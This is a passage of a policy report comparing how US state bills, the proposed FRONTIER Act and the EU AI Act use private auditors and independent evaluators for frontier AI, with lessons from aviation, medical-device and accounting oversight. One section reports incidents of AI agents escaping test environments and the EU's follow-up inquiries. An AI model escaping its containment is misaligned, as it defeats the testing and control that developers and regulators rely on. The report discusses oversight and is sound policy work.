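Suppose a thief uses an AI model to empty people's bank accounts, and the victims sue the developer. Under the first AI version of the bill, the developer could have raised its certificate as an affirmative defence, a ground on which a defendant can escape liability even if the claimant's allegations are true. Under the next version, the court would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care, and the victims would have had to prove that it didn't. The enacted law contains neither protection, and a company's audit under a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive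 of," the case.

A court can therefore hear about the audit and give it whatever weight it deserves. Mondaq calls the meaning of the phrase unclear and suggests that an audit could count in the company's favour. It could also count against the company. The clause mentions that an audit took place but not whether the result was good, so the victims could point to a report that warned of the flaw the thief exploited. A developer that ignored the warning might be worse off than if it had never hired the auditor.

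The clause may not change much in practice. American courts already tend to treat compliance with industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. SB 813 makes it harder to argue that a judge should disregard an audit altogether, but it offers much weaker protection than Dean Ball's safe harbour.

It is also unclear which standards will qualify, and no audit can meet a qualifying standard until the Government Operations Agency identifies one. An earlier version of the bill would have had a new state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law drops the commission and has the agency consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

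### Virginia's study and other state efforts

Virginia has not licensed any testers. Its governor approved HB 797 on 8 April 2026, and the law took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The bill's title suggests that a licensing scheme is operating. An earlier version would have created one, and LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) still shows that version's summary beside the word "enacted".

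The Act that passed, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, including whether anyone can measure the relevant risks and what a scheme would cost. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider licensing and which state agency could run it. Its report was due by 1 November 2026, and the legislature would need to pass another law before Virginia could license IVOs.

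Connecticut has opted for a pilot. In New York, S10373 and A11636 are bills and place no duties on developers or testers.

### The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again.

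The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require "large" frontier developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. "Very large" developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed IVO of whether their frameworks and practices are good enough. Both groups consist of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the bill separates them by how much money they earned and spent over the previous three years.

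| Size | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and IVO assessment |

A company has to meet both financial tests. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need the federal audit but would be too small to need Illinois's. A laboratory that spent $30 billion but earned only $4 billion would be exempt from the IVO requirement, no matter how dangerous its models were. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

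The bill's yearly audit closely follows the Illinois model, in places word for word. The developer would hire the auditor, neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the results. The auditor would not need a license. The main improvement is that auditors would be entitled to access personnel and systems as well as documents.

Federal officials might also see more than their counterparts in Illinois. One clause on the audit gives them access only to a redacted report. But the bill's general rule on redactions requires a developer that redacts part of a publication to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system. Congress would do well to clarify which rule applies.

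### Licensed testers for the largest developers

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to Illinois's.

This standard compares costs and benefits and sets no ceiling on danger. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. On a simple calculation, the model would pass if its expected benefits were $50 billion and fail if they were $500 million. An IVO would need people who could forecast economic benefits as well as test for biological or cyber risks, and it might have to get much of the information about benefits from the developer.

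To obtain a licence, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, staff qualifications and subcontractors, how it would get problems fixed, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could approve the plan only after finding every part adequate, and could ask panels of experts for advice. An accounting firm could subcontract the technical work to evaluators but would remain responsible for all of it.

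The applicant would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves the details to regulations on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. It expressly bans linking the yearly auditor's payment to results. It has no such express ban for IVOs, but the regulations could add one. A very large developer would retain its own IVO and presumably pay it. Officials would therefore have to decide how an organisation can be independent of an industry that supplies most of its income.

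The IVO requirement has no fixed starting date. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence going to an organisation able to take on a client. The requirement would never take effect if no applicant qualified for a licence.

Once hired, the IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of one report every six months. The bill sets out what happens each time:

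1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment. The report names any failure it has found, recommends corrections and describes any limits on its access.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
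4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings together with the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report to both at once means the developer can't soften it before the government reads it. The Under Secretary and the attorney general could also demand the unredacted version and the evidence behind it. If officials thought the public version hid too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redactions. The bill would also entitle an IVO to the unredacted records, people and systems it reasonably needs, and the only confidentiality rules developers could impose would be ones "narrowly tailored" to protect business secrets. Under the November agreements, by contrast, OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo Research can talk to freely.

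The IVO would have seven days to send a further report if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for instance because the model had gained a new ability. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a finding, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it.

### Corrective action and emergency orders

The bill would require a developer to respond to its IVO's recommendations, but it doesn't clearly require the developer to carry them out. The developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to respond or misrepresenting what it had done. If it replied honestly that it planned to do very little, the IVO would state that the response was inadequate, and the Under Secretary would know about the problem. The bill instructs the Under Secretary to write regulations on when corrective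 action becomes compulsory, and these would determine whether the developer had to fix the problem.

If an IVO decided that a model's failings posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violating an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

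The Secretary could reject the IVO's judgement or act without a referral. Even so, the bill would create a formal way for a tester's findings to lead to a restriction on a model. No such process existed when the government restricted Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026.

### Licence loss and immunity for IVOs

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if, for instance, the IVO misled officials about its methods, seriously breached its approved plan, lost its independence from the industry or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard.

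An IVO could avoid that last penalty by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to put their concerns in writing, since an IVO that stays silent about a flaw could be penalized if someone later discovers it.

The bill would otherwise protect IVOs heavily. Victims could not sue a licensed IVO under federal or state law if a catastrophic risk from a model it had assessed became reality. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the bill's rules and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Victims usually couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until a court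 had considered a request to dismiss the case.

People who suffered only financial or property damage would have no claim against the IVO, even if it had deliberately hidden a problem. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines in its section on IVOs apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO would mainly risk its licence, along with any punishment under general laws against deceiving the government.

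Immunity might still be necessary to attract testers. A disaster could cost far more than any testing organisation owns, and a careful non-profit might refuse to sign an opinion that could bankrupt it. But immunity would also prevent victims from suing a negligent tester.

Developers would get no such protection, which is the reverse of Ball's plan. The bill contains no safe harbour, presumption or affirmative defence for a company with a favourable report from an auditor or an IVO. Under ordinary rules, a developer could still offer the report in court as evidence that it had been careful, but victims could offer evidence that it hadn't.

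### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including outside auditing and verification for catastrophic risks. It doesn't define "new". If the word means obligations beyond those in federal law, the bill could displace any part of Illinois's audit duty that goes further than the federal one. If it means obligations in laws that states pass after the bill, Illinois could keep its audits.

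California's register might survive on either reading, because it places duties on auditors rather than developers. A future California law that required developers to undergo testing would be much more vulnerable. State attorneys general could keep a role by opting in to the federal system, which would let them receive reports and sue developers for violations.

Illinois's Act prepares for federal action by requiring state officials to designate any federal law with substantially equivalent or stricter rules on audits and incident reporting. A developer could then declare that it would comply with the federal law, and Illinois would accept this as compliance with its own. If the developer then broke the federal rules, it would also violate Illinois law, and the state's attorney general could seek penalties.

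As of December 2026, the rules for private testers in these state laws and in the federal bill compare as follows.

| Scheme and status | Who selects the tester | Who pays | Who licenses the tester | Who receives the report | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 audit: law, audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Developer; the public and state officials get a redacted copy | Satisfies the audit duty; no defence in court |
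| California AB 1405 auditor: law, registration compulsory from 2029 | Client | Client | Nobody, but the auditor must register | Client | None under AB 1405; may count in court if it meets an SB 813 standard |
| California SB 813 IVO: law, criteria due May 2027 | Client, if it wants one | Client, at market rates | Government Operations Agency, by designation | Not specified | Relevant in court but not conclusive |
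| FRONTIER Act audit: bill | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Developer; the public and officials get a redacted copy, and the Under Secretary may get a full one | Would satisfy the audit duty; no defence in court |
| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment: bill | Very large developer | Presumably the developer | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Under Secretary and developer together; the public gets a redacted copy | Would satisfy the assessment duty and could lead to an emergency order; no defence in court |

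## What EU law asks of private testers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI with a sensitive purpose and for the most capable general-purpose models, and private testers have a different role under each. A tool that sorts job applications counts as "high-risk", as does AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU member state authorises to check products against EU law. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, don't need this approval, but their developers can follow a voluntary code of practice that calls for tests by independent outsiders. A company that builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model has to follow the high-risk rules for the tool, while OpenAI has to follow the general-purpose rules for the model.

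### High-risk systems and notified bodies

The developer of a high-risk system has to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who carries it out, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the dates now in force.

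| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, that fully follow EU-recognised technical standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for other sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and safety in electricity supply | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
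| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A developer that assesses itself checks its quality management system and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. No outsider has to approve the result. The Commission can extend notified-body checks to hiring, credit scoring and the other sensitive uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the checks.

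The original dates were 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products, but the EU postponed both in July 2026. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national systems for conformity assessment. The European Commission's earlier proposal for these changes also reported delays in designating the bodies that would carry out the assessments.

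The two delays make each other worse. A developer of facial recognition can assess its own system only if it follows the standards, so if the standards still don't exist in December 2027, every such developer will need a notified body. The amendments should increase the supply of notified bodies a little. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an organisation can now make one application to become a notified body under both the AI Act and the law for a particular kind of product.

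### Independence and the value of a certificate

The developer normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees. Article 31 of the Act requires the body to be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body's managers and assessors may not help to design or market high-risk AI, or do consulting work that could compromise their judgement. These restrictions rule out the kind of side income that seems to have made New York's emissions stations lenient. But a developer that dislikes one notified body can still take its next product to another.

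A public authority assesses any biometric system that needs outside approval and will be used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. The EU therefore already uses public testers for some of the systems that a government could use to do the most harm to its own people.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the developer's quality management system and the product's technical documentation. It has a right to see training and test data where relevant. If the developer's own tests don't satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests itself, and as a last resort it can demand access to the model's parameters.

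The resulting certificate shows that the notified body found that the system and its documentation met the requirements at the time. A certificate for a biometric system can last up to four years, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about frontier models can become misleading within weeks. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

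A developer remains responsible for its system after a notified body certifies it. National authorities can still order the developer to fix or withdraw a system that complies with the Act but endangers people. They may need this power, since a notified body once certified the maker of breast implants filled with industrial silicone.

### When the Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators

The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. It presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had only about 5 to 15 developers in mind. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds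 of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models but leaves open who does the testing. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". The firm commitment to use outsiders comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). A developer that signs this chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders test its model, in addition to its own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies:

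- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm and know of no difference that makes it materially more dangerous.
- The developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

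A smaller or cheaper model might qualify for the "similarly safe" exception, but a new flagship model rarely will, because it usually outscores its predecessors. The developer can compare the new model with one released before the Code appeared in July 2025, even if no outsider ever tested the older model. The exception for developers who search for an outside evaluator and fail to find one could matter more, because there are few evaluators. The developer decides whether an exception applies but has to justify the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

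Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk as well as experience of testing models. The Code always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. SecureBio might be qualified to test for biological risks but not for cyberattacks, so a developer may need several evaluators. Evaluators must also have suitable security precautions and agree to protect any confidential information they need.

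Under the Code, an "independent external" evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The definition doesn't mention ordinary fees. A tester with many clients could probably charge the developer a fee and still qualify, but a tester that got most of its income from one developer would have trouble qualifying. Nobody licenses these evaluators. The developer chooses them and explains its choice to the AI Office. The European Commission is now working with outside experts on more detailed requirements for independence and qualifications.

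### What evaluators may see and publish

The Code's signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's chain of thought, some of its internal workings, relevant training data and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. OpenAI, which signed the Code, gave SecureBio four with its Astra model. This is far less than the Code suggests, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

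The Code also bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission, which limits what developers can learn from the tests.

Evaluators who test a model after its release have stronger rights. The developer must give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable released version, including a version with fewer safeguards if one exists, and must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 contracts required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. But the 30-day limit doesn't cover tests before release, when a warning would be most useful.

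The AI Office is the main recipient of results from those earlier tests. By the time a model goes on sale, the developer must send the office a report with the results of all relevant evaluations, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. The report includes any outside evaluators' own reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. By contrast, Illinois's law entitles officials only to a redacted copy of an audit. Under the Code, the public may get only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

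The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, and an outside evaluator can't block a release. The developer's report must explain whether and how the evaluator's input affected the decision.

### What signing the Code proves

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and access to its models.

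Developers who sign the Code only promise to follow it, and its opening pages state that even following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Article 55 presumes compliance only for developers that follow harmonised European standards, and lets others rely on the Code as evidence until such standards exist. Mondaq therefore overstates the Code's effect when it describes signatories as benefiting from a "presumption of compliance". A favourable outside evaluation supports a developer's case but does not prove compliance.

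Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluators, and Meta did not sign any part of the Code. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

### The dispute during drafting

The Decoder reported that the Code's first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office and suitable third parties. By March 2025 this had become perhaps the most disputed measure in the Code. As industry opposition grew, Soder and Oueslati (2025) defended the measure in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement published by the European think tank interface.

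They argue that developers have a financial interest in favourable results and that testers of general-purpose models have unusual freedom to choose their methods, which makes it easy to bias the outcome. They also point out that other EU laws require very large online platforms to have an outside audit every year and can require outside checks of medical devices and machines. They question why the most powerful AI models should be exempt when syringes and boilers need such checks.

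The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the AI Act lets developers assess their own AI for tasks such as keeping an electricity supply safe. The argument about freedom to choose methods is stronger, but it applies equally to an outside tester that wants to keep a client.

Soder and Oueslati also argue that one compulsory assessment of a general-purpose model would spare the small European companies that build on it from each having to check its safety. These companies usually can't make the developer prove that the model is safe, and can't afford to test it thoroughly themselves. Soder and Oueslati consider the cost of an assessment minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. This answers the complaint that outside testing would stifle innovation, at least for the largest developers.

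Industry was also concerned about the sensitivity of the technology and the shortage of testers. Meta objected to the Code as a whole. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta has a reasonable legal point about outside testing, since Article 55 doesn't expressly require it.

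The final text of the Code is close to what interface wanted. Soder and Oueslati had proposed compulsory outside assessment unless a four-week search failed to find a qualified assessor, and the Code's search period of 20 business days is the same length. Industry gained the exception for "similarly safe" models. The Code omits interface's proposal for an official accreditation scheme, so developers have more freedom in choosing evaluators than Soder and Oueslati intended.

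### The AI Office's power to test models itself

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without relying on evaluators whom the developer chose. After consulting the AI Board, it can do this to judge compliance when the developer's information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface, or access to its source code.

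It can also appoint experts to do the evaluation for it. They must be independent of all AI developers, so this comes closer than the Code to the ideal of testers whom developers neither choose nor pay. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the detailed rules on access and selecting experts, which took effect on 10 August 2026.

A developer that obstructs an evaluation or ignores a formal request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation of Illinois's audit rules. In serious cases, the AI Office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

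The office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and copy the UK institute's faster hiring and higher pay.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, established on 1 June 2026, supports the AI Office. At least 80% of its members must come from the EU or associated European countries, with no more than three from any one country, The Next Web reports. If the panel finds that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can issue a "qualified alert", which gives the office grounds to investigate. A third of the members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but the panel itself can't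 compel a developer to do anything. The Commission has also named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

### The first uses of these powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests covered safety, including developers' use of independent outside evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission enclosed guidance on how to carry out an outside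 evaluation. Officials have thus begun to set expectations for testers' work, even without a licensing scheme.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there were, which models were involved and which incidents happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that requests for information were the usual first step and that investigations could follow.

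Virkkunen also called outside testing of very capable models an obligation under the AI Act. Signatories have clearly promised it, but Meta could argue that the Act lets it rely on equally good internal tests, and courts don't have to accept the Commission's reading.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a bigger legal question of whether the Act covers escapes from a developer's own test environment. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, but an agent may escape during testing, before its model is released. The Code is clearer because its signatories agree to assess risks throughout development. If the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, the AI Office may have trouble investigating the kind of incident that most worries METR and Apollo Research.

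### The international statement on independent evaluation

Support for outside testing extends beyond the EU. Jefferson Public Radio, citing Finland's foreign ministry, reported in October 2026 that nearly 30 countries back a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Such a statement doesn't oblige developers to do anything. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries could work with California and use their combined economic influence to persuade the largest AI companies to follow the state's safety guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects an international framework for evaluating commercial AI to be very hard to create until the United States has its own.

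## Whether a regulator can rely on a private tester's report

Regulators in Europe and America will learn about most AI models from reports that someone else wrote. A regulator can give a favourable report one of three levels of weight.

- Evidence. The regulator weighs the report with everything else it knows and is free to disagree.
- Presumption. The developer counts as compliant unless the regulator proves otherwise.
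- Final answer. The report settles the matter, and the regulator can't reopen it.

A wrong report does more damage at each step. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 10 are too dangerous to release. The tester passes 3 of those 10 and 81 of the 90 safe ones, so the regulator receives 84 favourable reports, 3 of them wrong. Reviewing a report costs the regulator $1 million and gives it a two-in-three chance of catching a wrong one. Under a presumption, it reviews one report in five.

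| Weight of the report | Reports reviewed | Cost of review | Dangerous models released, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 84 | $84m | 1 |
| Presumption | About 17 | $17m | 2.6 |
| Final answer | 0 | $0 | 3 |

Reviewing everything costs $42 million for each dangerous release it prevents. That is worth paying if such a release has a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, an expected loss of $50 million. It would be far too much to pay for a product like a toaster, which can do much less harm. How much a regulator should rely on a tester's report therefore depends on how much harm a wrong report could do, as well as on how good the tester is.

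The report's legal status matters more once the model is released. If the report counts as evidence, the regulator can act as soon as it changes its mind. If the report creates a presumption of compliance, the regulator must first gather proof to rebut it, while people go on using the model. If the report is final, the regulator may have to get the tester's approval withdrawn or wait for a new law.

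No AI law described so far makes a private tester's report final, and California's explicitly states that an audit isn't conclusive. But a regulator without the staff to question reports will end up treating them as final anyway. American aviation is the best-documented example of this.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but manufacturers' employees do much of the checking for it. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's engineers, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included plans covering MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots.

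MCAS acted on a reading from one of two sensors on the fuselage. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX, but that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff, said that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months proved that the regulatory system itself was flawed. The committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA too close to Boeing. According to Plane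 & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the committee also found that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, so hiring more experts would not have been enough.

Boeing's engineers were checking their own employer's plane, a much worse arrangement than hiring outside testers such as METR or Apollo Research. But an AI regulator could still make the FAA's mistake of delegating so much that it no longer understood the most dangerous feature of the product it was approving.

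In 2018, Congress directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation, but it repealed those instructions in 2020, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021). The 2020 Act also made it unlawful for a manufacturer to put undue pressure on employees who do certification work. The FAA must now approve those employees itself and appoint safety advisers to work with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*.

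The FAA has since added its own rules, listed in its *Certification Reform Efforts*. Manufacturers must investigate every allegation of interference and report the results. Boards of specialists from outside a project review new designs, including the Boeing 777X. Manufacturers' certification staff may also speak to FAA officials at any time, whereas OpenAI's employees have no comparable right to talk to Apollo's testers.

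Congress kept delegation because the FAA would need a far larger staff to do all the work itself. But direct government checks can also go wrong. The Senate Commerce Committee found that when the FAA retested the 737 MAX, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An AI developer could similarly influence a regulator's tests if the regulator repeats a tester's work on the developer's premises and the developer's staff set up the test.

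### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system under EU medical device law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

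A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV. In February 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But a notified body with evidence of a possible breach had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the certification rules exist to protect patients, and left national law to decide when patients can claim damages.

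National courts reached conflicting decisions on whether certifiers were liable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In a separate 2020 case, it accepted that a notified body that culpably breaches its duties can be liable for harm to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, the Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Women who received the implants thus waited more than a decade to learn whether the certifier was liable to them.

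PIP had deceived TÜV too, as TÜV argued in its defence, but a certifier that looks only at what the manufacturer prepares for an announced visit is easy to deceive. Purchase records could have shown whether PIP was buying enough approved gel for the implants it sold. The EU drew this lesson in its 2017 medical device regulation, which requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples.

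Testers of AI models face a similar problem when the developer chooses which model, documents and staff they see. The closest equivalent to PIP's purchase records might be the logs of a developer's computing use, which could reveal a training run that nobody mentioned.

### Recognised laboratories in American workplaces

Private testing can also work well enough that the public hardly notices it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, requires employers to use approved versions of many kinds of electrical equipment. Approval usually comes from a "nationally recognized testing laboratory", a private body that the manufacturer pays. The best known is Underwriters Laboratories. The Korea Times article recounts that an insurance investigator founded it in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were burning down buildings.

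OSHA's accreditation rules cover the laboratory rather than each product. A laboratory must show that it has the equipment, trained staff and written procedures for the test standards it wants to use, and that it is independent of the manufacturers and employers concerned. OSHA recognises it only for those standards. The first recognition lasts five years. OSHA audits laboratories and can withdraw recognition.

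After the first test, the laboratory must inspect factories to check that later units match the one it approved, and carry out field inspections to check that manufacturers use its mark properly. These checks are meant to catch frauds like PIP's, in which the product differed from its approved design.

OSHA doesn't retest products that a laboratory has approved, so the approval nearly settles whether a design is acceptable. Employers still have to install and use the equipment safely.

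This degree of trust suits electrical equipment for reasons that mostly don't apply to frontier AI. The test standards are public and specific, so another laboratory can repeat a test and expect the same result. Faulty equipment tends to cause shocks and fires, which people notice, and a large laboratory has so many customers that it doesn't depend on any one of them. AI regulators could still copy OSHA's practice of recognising a laboratory only for the tests it can do, so that SecureBio, for example, could get a licence for biology alone.

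### Inspecting the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of accounting firms' audits of listed American companies. Its main measure is the "Part I.A deficiency rate", the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The rates below combine PCAOB figures with those in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

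| Audits inspected | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | Not included |
| The four largest firms | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) alone | 37% | 28% | 5% |

*Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports 2025 deficiency rates of 34% and 33% for the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. Audits of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding fault in 66% of those they selected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). All these results came from a mature profession with detailed standards and an inspector that everyone knew about.

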